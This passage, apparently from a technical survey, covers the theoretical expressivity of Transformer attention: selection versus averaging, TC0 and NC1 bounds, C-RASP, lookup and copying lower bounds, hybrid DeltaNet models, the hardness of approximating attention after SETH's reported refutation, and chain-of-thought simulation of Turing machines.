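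*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) presents a softmax Transformer that computes parity, so the impossibility of parity does not carry over to softmax. Hahn notes that equally strong limits for softmax would be very hard to prove. For example, showing that softmax Transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas would settle a long-open problem about circuits.

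### Is pure selection a realistic model?

One argument for modelling attention as pure selection is Hahn's point that trained heads often concentrate on a few positions. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Transformers trained on bracket languages learned almost unique-hard attention in their second layer. They also point out that parity is hard to learn in practice, even though some softmax Transformers can compute it. On parity, pure selection therefore predicts how trained models behave better than the full expressive power of softmax does.

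Majority is the main counterexample to treating every head as sharp, because trained Transformers do learn it. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which Transformers solved counting tasks by spreading their attention evenly, which unique-hard attention forbids. Although many heads are sharp, a few that average are enough to take the network beyond AC0.

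Pure selection with rightmost tie-breaking overestimates how well trained Transformers do on the flip-flop task. Two layers of it solve the task perfectly at every length, while trained Transformers make errors. Softmax attention can imitate these two layers if its temperature falls as the input grows, but an ordinary Transformer has no built-in way to lower the temperature with length.

The model is therefore more useful for constructions than for impossibility proofs. A masked construction carries over to softmax when the scores can be made sharp enough, but averaging may be able to do things that selection provably cannot.

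## What averaging adds to selection

Selection alone cannot compute majority, but a head that averages can do it in one layer. If the queries are all zero, every score is 0 and every position gets the same weight, so the head outputs the mean of the values. If each 1 in the input has the value 1 and each 0 has the value 0, the mean for "10110" is 3/5. The feed-forward network then checks whether the mean is above one half. Softmax and average-hard attention give the same output here because all the scores are tied.

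The check needs more precision as the string gets longer. With 501 ones among 1,001 bits, for example, the mean is about 0.5005. The number of bits per stored value therefore has to grow with $\log n$.

A single head can also select and average at once. If all the b's in a text tie for the highest score, average-hard attention averages over the b's alone. If an earlier layer has marked the tokens that immediately follow an a, the head outputs the share of b's that come right after an a.

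### From a fraction to a whole number

A mean is a count divided by the number of positions, but many tasks require the count itself. Yang and colleagues recover this count, the number $c$ of 1s up to position $i$, by adding a quadratic lookup.

1. One head averages over all positions up to $i$ and outputs $c/i$. Another averages over the same positions with a value of 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives $1/i$.
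2. In the next layer, the query is $(c/i,\, 1/i)$ and the key of position $j$ is $(2j,\, -j^2)$. The score is

$$\frac{2cj - j^2}{i} = \frac{c^2 - (c-j)^2}{i},$$

which is highest at $j = c$. The head copies the position number stored there, which is the count.

At the end of "10110", the query is $(3/5, 1/5)$ and positions 1 to 5 score 1, 1.6, 1.8, 1.6 and 1, so the head selects position 3. Dividing every score by $i$ doesn't change which is highest, so the network never has to multiply by $i$. But the division shrinks the gap between the top two scores to $1/i$, so softmax needs a temperature of about $1/n$ to select reliably. Position $c$ is always visible under causal masking, since there can't be more 1s than positions. Only a count of 0 needs a separate check.

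Softmax returns slightly wrong counts, and the errors can grow when a network compares them. To test whether three times the number of a's exceeds twice the number of b's, for example, the network multiplies the errors in those counts by 3 and 2. Yang and colleagues therefore scale up the attention scores by the sum of these coefficients, which keeps the total error below 1/4. A feed-forward network can then round the answer to true or false.

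Barceló and colleagues proved in 2024 that average-hard Transformers recognise every language definable in a temporal logic that includes such counts, comparisons between them, and arbitrary facts about single positions. Yang and colleagues extended this result to softmax attention with a temperature of $1/n$. The logic probably does not cover everything average-hard attention can do. Yang and colleagues conjecture that it cannot define the language of correctly matched brackets of two kinds, which average-hard Transformers can recognise.

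### Two ways to compute parity

Once a network has the count, it needs no extra step to find the parity. The position encoding can record whether each position number is odd, and the lookup can copy this record instead of the number. In "10110", which has three 1s, the last position looks up position 3 and retrieves "odd".

Yang and colleagues also give a formula for parity that does not need oddness in the position encoding. The number of 1s is odd exactly when no position has as many 1s strictly before it as from it onward. Here are the two counts for a string with three 1s and one with four:

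| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token in "10110"** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1s before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1s from here on | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Token in "10111"** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1s before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1s from here on | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At every position, the two counts add up to the total. If they are equal anywhere, the total is even, as in "10111", where both are 2 at position 4. Conversely, if the total is a positive even number $2h$, the counts are equal at the $(h+1)$-th 1, which has $h$ 1s before it and $h$ from it onward. If the string has no 1s, both counts are 0 everywhere.

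To evaluate the formula, predecessor heads first mark each position that comes right after a 1. Counting these marks up to position $i$ gives the number of 1s before it. Another head counts the 1s from $i$ onward, and the feed-forward network compares the two counts. The last position then checks whether the counts were equal at any position. But the head that counts from $i$ onward has to attend to later positions, which causal masking forbids, so a language model would have to use the lookup of "odd" instead.

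### The TC0 ceiling

Averaging lets Transformers compute some functions outside AC0, but everything they compute is still in TC0 as long as the depth is fixed and each number has only about $\log n$ bits.

A circuit can simulate most of an average-hard head the way it simulates a selecting one, by computing all the scores in parallel and marking the positions with the highest score. It then has to add up the marked values and divide by the number of marks, as Strobl (2023) explains in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. The division involves two numbers of about $\log n$ bits, so a table with polynomially many rows covers every case. The sum has $n$ terms, too many for a table, so the circuit needs majority gates. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of its other inputs are 1. A row of such gates, one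 for each $k$, counts the 1s in a single step, and the circuit can use such counts to do the addition.

Softmax also requires exponentials, but each one depends on a single score of about $\log n$ bits, so another table is enough.

The published versions of this bound differ in their assumptions about precision and uniformity. A circuit family is uniform if one simple procedure can construct the circuit for any input length, which prevents the circuits from having answers to uncomputable problems built in.

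- Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) placed average-hard attention in TC0 without uniformity. They did not assume logarithmic precision, but derived it from the condition that no function in the network produces numbers much longer than its inputs.
- Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved the bound for softmax with logarithmic precision and circuits that a machine with a memory of order $\log n$ can construct.
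- Strobl obtained the same uniformity for average-hard attention, assuming $c_1 \log n + c_0$ bits for some constants.
- Chiang (2025) strengthened the uniformity for softmax with logarithmic precision. In his version, a machine can answer any question about a single gate in time proportional to $\log n$.

With a constant number of bits throughout, Kolaitis and Sengupta report, softmax and average-hard Transformers recognise only languages in AC0.

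### When padding makes the match exact

These results put an upper limit on what Transformers can compute, but they do not show that Transformers can compute everything in TC0. A layer compares about $n^2$ pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ gates. An ordinary Transformer seems unable to do that much work in parallel.

Padding adds blank tokens to the input, and every layer can store intermediate results at their positions. The number of blank tokens grows as a power of $n$. If we pad a text of 1,000 tokens with a million blanks, each layer compares about a trillion pairs of positions instead of a million.

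Svete and colleagues describe two results from 2025. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded average-hard Transformers with logarithmic precision, using the same parameters for every input length, recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC0. London and Kanade studied softmax Transformers whose parameters may depend on the input length, provided a machine with logarithmic memory can compute those parameters. With padding and a width of order $\log n$, these Transformers match TC0 if precision is logarithmic and AC0 if it is constant.

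Svete and colleagues then showed that few other choices matter if the width times the number of bits grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, which lets a position's vector store the position's number. Under this condition, Transformers with softmax attention recognise the same languages as those with average-hard attention, and neither extra width nor precision beyond $\log n$ bits lets them recognise more.

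But it matters whether the storage space comes from width (more coordinates) or precision (more bits per coordinate). A vector can store one of a million positions as 20 one-bit coordinates or as one 20-bit coordinate. The Transformer stays in AC0 if only the number of coordinates grows with the input, but it reaches TC0 if the number of bits per coordinate grows, because a head can then store an average accurately enough to recover a count.

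The theorem allows the number of blanks to be any power of $n$, and even $n^3$ blanks are unrealistic for a long text. It therefore establishes which problems padded Transformers can solve in principle, but not how much padding a particular problem needs. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention that letting the width grow as a power of $n$ also reaches all of TC0.

### Five objects and an open question

Composing rearrangements of five objects, the usual candidate for a problem outside TC0, is NC1-complete. This means that it is in NC1 and that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. (With two objects, the task is just parity, since two swaps cancel out.)

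A Transformer of fixed depth with logarithmic precision therefore cannot solve the five-object task at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. If the two classes are equal, then by the padding theorem some padded Transformer of fixed depth solves the task.

This question was still open on 10 August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems. The entry also describes how close the known results come. In 1997, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least

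$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}, \qquad c \approx 2.41,$$

wires to compute parity. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that TC0 and NC1 must differ if a bound of this form holds for an NC1-complete problem with every $c$ above 1, at all sufficiently large depths. The known bound is weak in absolute terms. For a million bits and a depth of 5, it gives only about 1.2 million wires.

The usual methods for proving lower bounds fail because TC0 circuits can compute functions that seem indistinguishable from random ones, and most known proofs would give an efficient way to distinguish them. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

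AI systems have solved many related problems since August. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October that solve 372 open problems. The results he highlights concern approximation, randomness and matrix multiplication. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), OpenAI also broke a four-decade-old barrier for depth-three AC0 circuits. In November, the blog Computational Complexity reported in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The AC0 result concerns circuits without majority gates, and the VP ≠ VNP result concerns circuits that compute polynomials, so neither separates TC0 from NC1.

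### Averaging without selection

To see what selection contributes, we can take it away and keep only the averages. C-RASP is a small programming language for Transformers of this kind. Each position holds some true-or-false values and some whole numbers. A program can combine the truth values with "and", "or" and "not", and it can add, subtract and compare the numbers. Information moves between positions only through counts of the form

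$$C(i) = \#[\,j \le i : B(j)\,],$$

the number of positions up to $i$ where $B$ is true. A head with $W_Q = W_K = 0$ can do this, since it averages evenly over everything up to its own position.

Counting is enough for some tasks that selection alone cannot do. To check whether brackets of one kind are balanced, a program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones at each position. The string is balanced if this difference is never negative and ends at zero. The program checks the first condition by counting the positions where the difference is negative.

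Altabaa and colleagues' program checks strings with several kinds of brackets and a fixed limit on nesting by counting openings and closings separately for each kind and depth. In "( [ ) ]", the round bracket closes at depth 2, where no round bracket has opened, so the program finds more closings than openings and rejects the string. The program needs three levels of nested counting.

However, C-RASP cannot check whether two kinds of brackets match when they can nest to unlimited depth, or compute parity. Of the two parity constructions above, one looks up a position by its number and the other counts tokens to the right, and C-RASP lacks both operations.

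Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved in 2025 that C-RASP recognises the same languages as softmax Transformers with fixed precision, and that the equivalence holds layer for layer. These Transformers round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside the attention sums. Without that exception they would be confined to AC0 and could not compute majority.

Altabaa and colleagues point out that the simulation behind this equivalence needs separate counts for every possible query vector, because averages cannot depend on a query. With $d$ coordinates of $p$ bits each, there are $2^{pd}$ possible vectors, or $2^{1024}$ for 64 coordinates of 16 bits.

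### The price of a lookup without selection

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues used a simple lookup task to prove that every simulation has exponential overhead. The input lists $L = 2^m$ entries followed by a query. Each entry has a key of $m$ signs and a value of $1$ or $-1$. Every possible key occurs exactly once, in a fixed order, and the model must return the value stored under the query's key.

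**The lower bound** follows from counting. Suppose a C-RASP program uses $s$ different counts. Before the query arrives, each count is a whole number between 0 and $L$, so together they can take at most $(L+1)^s$ combinations of values. The final position learns about the entries only through these counts. If two different lists of values led to the same combination, the program would give the same answer for both, even when the query asks for an entry where they differ. Since there are $2^L$ possible lists, the program needs

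$$(L+1)^s \ge 2^L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \ge \frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)}.$$

This bound is of order $2^m/m$, no matter how deeply the counts are nested. A program with one count per key solves the task, so the bound is tight up to a factor of about $m$.

The same argument applies to Transformers with uniform attention. Each head's sum over the entries is fixed before the query arrives, and it can take at most $2^{p+m}$ values per coordinate if numbers have $p$ bits. With $D$ layers, the width must be at least

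$$\frac{2^m}{D(p+m)}.$$

**The upper bound** takes one softmax head and a residual stream of width $m+2$, with $m$ coordinates for the key, one for the value and one for the answer. The score is the dot product of the two keys times $\tfrac12 \ln(3m)$. Each sign in which an entry's key differs from the query therefore divides its weight by $3m$. There are $\binom{m}{t}$ keys that differ in $t$ signs, so the wrong entries together weigh

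$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \binom{m}{t} \frac{1}{(3m)^t} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{3m}\right)^m - 1 < 0.4$$

times as much as the right one. The query position also matches its own key, but its value is 0. Even if every wrong entry has the opposite value, the right one outweighs them, so the sign of the output is correct. The head gives the right entry only about 42 to 43 per cent of the weight, which is enough because the answer is just a sign.

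The highest score is $\tfrac{m}{2}\ln(3m)$, or about 41 for a million entries. This score has to grow with the number of entries, but the number of bits only has to grow like $\log m$.

For a Transformer with 32 layers and 16-bit numbers, the bounds are:

| Entries | $m$ | Width with one softmax head | Counts needed in C-RASP | Width needed with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 12 | at least 103 | at least 2 |
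| about 1 million | 20 | 22 | at least 52,000 | at least 911 |
| about 1 billion | 30 | 32 | at least 36 million | at least 729,000 |

The gap is exponential in $m$, the logarithm of the number of entries. A selecting head therefore needs width only logarithmic in the number of entries, while uniform attention needs almost one coordinate per entry, shared among the layers. This bound does not rule out uniform attention in a large model with a list of ordinary length. In small trained models, however, the gap appears on much shorter lists: those with uniform attention did little better than chance on 64 entries.

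The proof also depends on the order of the input. The query comes last, and causal masking prevents the entries before it from attending to it, so the averages have to preserve every value that the query might refer to.

### Why one induction step lies outside C-RASP

On the lookup task, C-RASP needs more counts as the number of keys grows. On the induction task, it fails even with a fixed alphabet of four symbols, no matter how large the program is.

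Altabaa and colleagues derive this from a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that C-RASP cannot recognise a certain language. The language consists of the strings over a, b and e that contain two b's in a row once all e's are deleted, so "a b e e b" belongs to it but "b e a b" does not. Pure selection recognises it easily, since a head with rightmost tie-breaking can find the last token that was not an e. Prefix counts give the number of a's and b's so far but not which came last, and nesting the counts does not recover that order.

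An induction step would reveal which came last. Replace every a with "q a", every b with "q b" and every e with "e e". The string "b e b" becomes

$$q\; b\; e\; e\; q\; b.$$

At the second q, the answer to the induction task is the token that followed the previous q. This token is b, the last non-e symbol before the current one. A string therefore belongs to the language exactly when the answer at the q before some b is also b.

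If a C-RASP program could do the induction step, another C-RASP program could simulate it on the longer string by keeping two sets of values at each original position, one for each half of the pair. It would count the positions where a b follows a b in this sense and accept if there is at least one. The second program would then recognise the language, which no C-RASP program can do. Altabaa and colleagues extend the argument to any fixed number of hops, using a few more symbols for longer chains.

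The result also applies to softmax Transformers with fixed precision outside attention and no position encodings, because they are equivalent to C-RASP. They cannot do one induction step correctly at every length, even though their heads compare queries with keys. The set of possible scores is fixed, so a head cannot keep sharpening its selection as the sequence grows.

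## What selection costs in memory and time

A summary made before the question is known can't preserve everything that might be needed to answer it. Attention avoids this problem by keeping a key and a value for every earlier token. Storing them takes memory that grows with the length of the text, and the time to compare every query with every key grows with the square of that length.

### When the question comes last

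Suppose a model reads $n$ random bits and then a number $q$, and must output the $q$-th bit. When a recurrent model reads $q$, its only information about the earlier bits is in its state. The state corresponds to Alice's message to Bob, so it needs at least $n$ bits for the same reason.

Tolerating mistakes helps less than one might hope. A model that answers a fraction $p$ of the questions correctly still needs at least

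$$n\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr)$$

bits. For 90 per cent accuracy that is $0.53\,n$.

An attention head can use the lookup codes described earlier to find the bit with keys of only about $\log n$ coordinates. But it stores $n$ of these keys, so its total memory is larger than the $n$ bits a recurrent model would need. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, 128 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers, the stored keys and values (the KV cache) take half a megabyte per token, or about 524 gigabytes for a million tokens.

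The memory a recurrent model needs depends heavily on the order of the input. If $q$ comes before the bits, the model needs only a counter of about $\log n$ bits and one more bit for the answer. Counting also takes little memory. Alsmann and colleagues show that state-space models with diagonal gates and logarithmic precision can recognise the strings $a^n b^n c^n$, which requires comparing three counts. A small state becomes a handicap when a later question may concern any part of the text.

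Copying is the extreme case, because the model has to reproduce the whole text. After reading it, a model with $b$ bits of state can produce at most $2^b$ different continuations. It therefore copies random strings of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ correctly with probability at most $2^b/V^n$.

A Transformer can copy a string by position, attending to the $t$-th token of the original when it writes the $t$-th token of the copy. It can also copy by content, using an induction head that matches the last $k$ tokens written and retrieves the token that followed them in the original. Copying by content fails only if some block of $k$ tokens occurs twice in the original. In a random string of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, the probability of such a repeat is at most $n^2/(2V^k)$, which is 0.16 per cent for 1,000 letters from an alphabet of 26 and $k = 6$. To keep this probability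 small as the string gets longer, $k$ only has to grow like $\log n$.

### Recurrent layers that imitate a lookup

Some recurrent layers store key-value pairs in a matrix. Gated DeltaNet, which several recent open models use, keeps a matrix $S$ in each head. If we leave out its gates for forgetting and for the strength of each write, the update is

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + (v_i - S_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^{\top},$$

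where $k_i$ has length 1. The layer subtracts whatever $S$ held under the key $k_i$ and writes $v_i$ in its place, so that $S_i k_i = v_i$. To read, it multiplies $S$ by a query.

This reading step is linear and has no softmax to suppress partial matches, so a query that overlaps with several keys retrieves a blend of their values. A matrix with 128 columns can hold at most 128 linearly independent keys with arbitrary values. Any further key is a linear combination of those, so its value is already determined.

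The linear limit is reached long before the counting bound. One such head with 16-bit numbers has 262,144 bits of state, and a model with 1,024 of them has about 268 million, enough in principle to store 17 million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So counting bits does not show that a recurrent model of this size must forget anything in a text of ordinary length. The difficulty is storing the text so that a later query can retrieve it.

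Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proved that they can do a task that neither kind does well alone. The model reads bits $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ and then an index $j$, and must output $Y_j$ if the string has an even number of 1s and the opposite bit otherwise. All stored numbers have a fixed number of bits.

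- A hybrid with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers solves the task directly, with a width of order $\log n$. The DeltaNet layer tracks the parity. One attention layer then reads the index, and the next retrieves the bit.
- Attention layers alone, with fixed depth and a width of order $\log n$, cannot compute the parity unless the model first writes a number of intermediate tokens that grows as a power of $n$.
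- DeltaNet layers alone need at least $n-1$ bits of state, however many intermediate tokens they write, since those tokens come after the lost bits. (The bound is $n-1$ because for odd $n$, a string and its complement have the same answer to every question.)

The attention layers in this construction select exactly, even though they use softmax. Each position has a code of $m$ signs, and any two codes differ in at least a third of them. The score is 0 for a match and at most $-\sqrt{2m}/3$ for a mismatch, so for large enough $m$ the exponential of every mismatch score rounds to zero. In a format with 16 binary digits after the point, this requires $m \approx 625$ and a key dimension of about 1,250, roughly ten times the usual size. Scaling up $W_Q$ can't widen the gap between scores, because the model normalises its queries and keys.

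Steifer's motivating example is Qwen3-Next, a 48-layer model that alternates runs of Gated DeltaNet blocks with attention blocks. The developers of Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model in which DeltaNet replaces most attention layers, proved a similar separation. Unlike Steifer's, their bound for pure attention depends on an unproved conjecture. Hybrids still need a lot of memory for very long texts. If a quarter of the layers use attention, the cache is about a quarter of the size it would be in a pure attention model, but it still grows with every token.

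### Attention as a search for the largest dot product

Computing attention directly for $n$ tokens takes $n^2$ dot products, and generating one more token takes another $n$. An algorithm that found the keys with the largest dot products without computing the rest could be much faster.

Finding the largest dot product between a query and a list of vectors is called maximum inner product search. Any fast algorithm for attention would also solve this problem, as Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, show with a short reduction. Let $x_i$ and $y_j$ be vectors of whole numbers. Use the $y_j$ as both keys and values, multiply each $x_i$ by

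$$\beta = 8\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil,$$

and use the result as a query. The dot product of $x_i$ with the head's output is then the average score $E_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_i \cdot y_j)$, where the $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. If $M_i$ is the highest score,

$$0 \le M_i - E_i \le \frac{\ln n}{\beta} \le \frac18 .$$

The middle inequality holds because the entropy of $n$ weights is at most $\ln n$. Since $M_i$ is a whole number, rounding $E_i$ recovers it exactly. For a million keys, $\beta$ is 160 and the error is at most 0.09. Rounding works even with ties, because the head doesn't need to single out one position.

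### From orthogonal vectors to attention

To argue that no fast algorithm exists, researchers start from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of $n$ vectors with entries 0 and 1, the problem is to decide whether some vector $a$ from one list and some vector $b$ from the other have $a \cdot b = 0$. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis is that no algorithm is substantially faster than checking all pairs. Under this hypothesis, for every $\delta > 0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{2-\delta}$ for vectors of dimension $c \log n$.

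A single attention head can solve the problem with the marker trick for failed lookups. Each $b_j$ has the value 1 and a key that scores $-\beta\, a_i \cdot b_j$ with the query for $a_i$. The marker has the value 0 and always scores $-\beta/2$. Any $b_j$ orthogonal to $a_i$ scores 0, which is above the marker's score, and every other $b_j$ scores $-\beta$ or less, which is below it. With $\beta = 2\ln(4n)$, the output is at least $1/(1 + 1/(4n))$ if some $b_j$ is orthogonal to $a_i$ and at most $1/4$ if none is.

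For example, let $a = (1,0,1)$ and let the other list contain $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. Then $\beta = 2\ln 8$, and the weights before normalisation are 1 for $(0,1,0)$, 1/64 for $(1,1,0)$ and 1/8 for the marker, so the output is 0.89. If we replace $(0,1,0)$ by $(0,1,1)$, the output falls to 0.2.

An algorithm that approximated attention for all inputs in time $n^{2-\delta}$, even with an error of 0.3, would therefore refute the hypothesis. The reduction uses scores as low as about $-(\log n)^2$. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result with scores of order $\log n$, starting from the problem of finding an approximately closest pair of vectors. For values between 0 and 1, it rules out any guaranteed error below 1/2, and an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 by always answering 1/2.

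In text generation, a system could spend a long time organising the cache before the next query arrives. But even after any polynomial amount of preprocessing, no algorithm that takes time $n^{1-\delta}$ per token can guarantee a useful approximation. Such an algorithm also can't guarantee that it will find a small set of keys that receives a constant share of the attention, even if such a set exists.

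All these bounds concern the worst case. They don't rule out methods that exploit regularities in real text, or implementations such as FlashAttention, which still compares all pairs but uses less memory. The lookups in theoretical constructions are also easier than the general problem. When a query's code exactly matches one of the key codes, a program that knows the codes can find the match with an ordinary hash table. The problem is hard when a head has to weigh many partial matches.

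### After the refutation of SETH

Researchers originally stated nearly all of these bounds under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH is a hypothesis about $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied when each of its clauses contains at most $k$ variables or their negations. Under SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm can solve $k$-SAT with $N$ variables in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$.

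SETH implies the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. Split the variables into two halves and list the $2^{N/2}$ possible assignments of each half. Turn every assignment into a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two vectors are orthogonal exactly when their assignments together satisfy the whole formula. An algorithm for orthogonal vectors with exponent $2-\delta$ would thus solve $k$-SAT in time of about $2^{(1-\delta/2)N}$. (The full proof first reduces the number of clauses.)

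In October 2026, OpenAI refuted SETH with an algorithm that solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in time

$$2^{O(N \log\log N/\sqrt{\log N})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis independently, and SETH falls with it.

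Huang and Chen maintain that the attention bounds still hold. The earlier proofs, by Alman and Song and by Gupta and colleagues, go from SETH to orthogonal vectors and then to attention. Only the first step has lost its premise, SETH, so the bounds still follow if we assume the orthogonal vectors hypothesis directly. A fast algorithm for $k$-SAT doesn't refute that hypothesis, because the reduction turns formulas into lists of vectors and not the other way round. Huang and Chen don't mention the bound by Haverbeck and colleagues, but its proof strengthens Alman and Song's, so that bound should still hold for the same reason.

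This reasoning is sound, but the hypothesis has lost its main support. Chukhin (2026) reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the hypothesis was still open in November, and that nobody knows how to use the new SAT algorithms to refute it. The best known algorithm for dimension $c \log n$ takes time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, which approaches $n^2$ as $c$ grows. Chukhin also proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need nearly $n^2$ gates if the dimension is a large enough power of $\log n$.

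That theorem is less reassuring than it seems. Fischer (2026) observes in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* that all the central hypotheses refuted in the autumn were refuted by algebraic algorithms. Such algorithms add and cancel many terms, which these circuits do badly. The hypothesis Fischer refuted had been a basis for lower bounds on orthogonal vectors of moderate dimension.

The closest precedent is 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why people believed that 3SUM needs quadratic time. The notes list many failed attempts and a personal opinion, and add that, unfortunately, no theorem makes 3SUM as central as SAT is to NP. Without SETH, the case that orthogonal vectors needs quadratic time looks much the same. In October, *Truly Subquadratic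 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave an algorithm that solves 3SUM in time $O(n^{1.9992})$.

The attention bounds are therefore best understood to mean that nobody knows a faster general method, and that finding one would also solve a well-studied problem. Refuting the assumption behind them might change little in practice. For a million tokens, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the running time, before constant factors.

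### Which heads allow faster algorithms

The known algorithms depend on the key dimension $d$ and on the size of the scores. For any fixed $d \ge 2$, Huang and Chen compute attention in time

$$n^{\,2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1)},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The temperature can be any positive number, since the time depends only on the logarithm of the numbers' size. This matches the best known exponent for maximum inner product search in every fixed dimension.

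In two dimensions the method builds on the convex hull of the keys:

1. For each query, it finds the highest score by a binary search around the corners of the hull.
2. It drops keys that score more than about $\log(n/\varepsilon)$ below the highest, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. Their weights add up to almost nothing.
3. The remaining keys lie within a band near the edge of the hull, which a distance threshold and at most two stretches of the boundary describe.
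4. It approximates the exponential by a polynomial, whose terms split into a factor from the query and a factor from the key. The algorithm can then sum the key factors over whole ranges at once.

When the dimension grows with $n$, running time also depends on the size of the scores. In the table, scores are dot products divided by $d$, and "about $n^2$" assumes the orthogonal vectors hypothesis.

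| Key dimension | Size of the scores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | up to any power of $n$ | nearly linear |
| 4 or 5 | up to any power of $n$ | $n^{4/3}$ |
| 8 or 9 | up to any power of $n$ | $n^{8/5}$ |
| growing, however slowly | up to any power of $n$ | about $n^2$ |
| growing more slowly than $\log n$ | at most of order $\log n$ | nearly linear |
| proportional to $\log n$ | growing more slowly than $\log n$ | nearly linear |
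| proportional to $\log n$ | of order $\log n$ | about $n^2$ |

The nearly linear cases with a growing dimension are of little use for selection. Scores that grow more slowly than $\log n$ are too close together for softmax to single out one of $n$ positions. If instead the dimension grows more slowly than $\log n$, the packing bound for lookup codes applies, and only a vanishing share of $n$ different keys can each outscore the others by a gap of order $\log n$. But in two dimensions, quadratic maximisation can select any position, and the algorithm is still nearly linear, though this requires large numbers.

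Real heads have too many dimensions to benefit from these algorithms. With $d = 128$, the exponent is 1.97, which would save a factor of 1.5 for a million tokens, ignoring the hidden factors, which grow with the dimension. With 32 dimensions, which Yao and colleagues found sufficient in a 7-billion-parameter model, the saving would be a factor of about 5. The algorithms also apply to wider heads if the matrix of queries or keys has low rank, but measured query and key matrices have only approximately low rank.

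## Selecting from tokens the model has written itself

A language model can write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Its heads can then select from this text as well as from the input. Each new token passes through all the layers, so a result from the last layer can serve as a query in the first layer.

A model with a single layer can follow four hops from position 1 through the eight pointers in the doubling example (5, 7, 8, 6, 2, 1, 3 and 4) by writing "5 2 7 3". The head uses each written number as its query and copies the pointer stored at that position. Following a thousand hops this way requires writing a thousand numbers one after another, so doubling, which needs 10 layers and no written tokens, is much faster.

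Written tokens help most where doubling fails. In the task of Chen and colleagues, the query comes after the tables, so the table entries cannot use it, and the known construction needs about one layer per hop. If the model writes down each hop's result, two layers are enough for any number of hops. One layer fetches the part of the query needed for that hop, and the other looks up the table entry. But with a fixed vocabulary, the model has to spell out each number, and identifying one position among a million takes 20 binary digits.

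### A Turing machine as a log of its steps

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and it works on one cell at a time. Its state and the symbol in the cell determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. A Transformer cannot overwrite earlier tokens, but it can keep a log of changes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use one written token for each step of the machine. It records the new state, the symbol written and the move. The full tape never appears anywhere, so the model has to reconstruct the cell it wants to read:

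1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's current cell.
2. It selects the latest earlier step at which the machine was at that cell.
3. It copies the symbol that the machine wrote in that step.

The feed-forward network then works out the next token from this symbol and the state in the last token.

One example is a machine that flips each symbol it reads between 0 and 1. In state A it then moves right and switches to B, and in state B it then moves left and switches to A. It starts in state A at cell 1 of a tape full of 0s.

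| Step | State | Current cell | Step selected | Symbol read | Token written (state, symbol, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | none | 0 | B, 1, right |
| 2 | B | 1 + 1 = 2 | none | 0 | A, 1, left |
| 3 | A | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | step 1 | 1 | B, 0, right |

In step 3 the machine is back at cell 1, so the head selects step 1 and retrieves its 1. In step 5 the machine reaches cell 1 again. Steps 1 and 3 both match, but the cell now holds the 0 from step 3, so the head must break the tie in favour of the later step.

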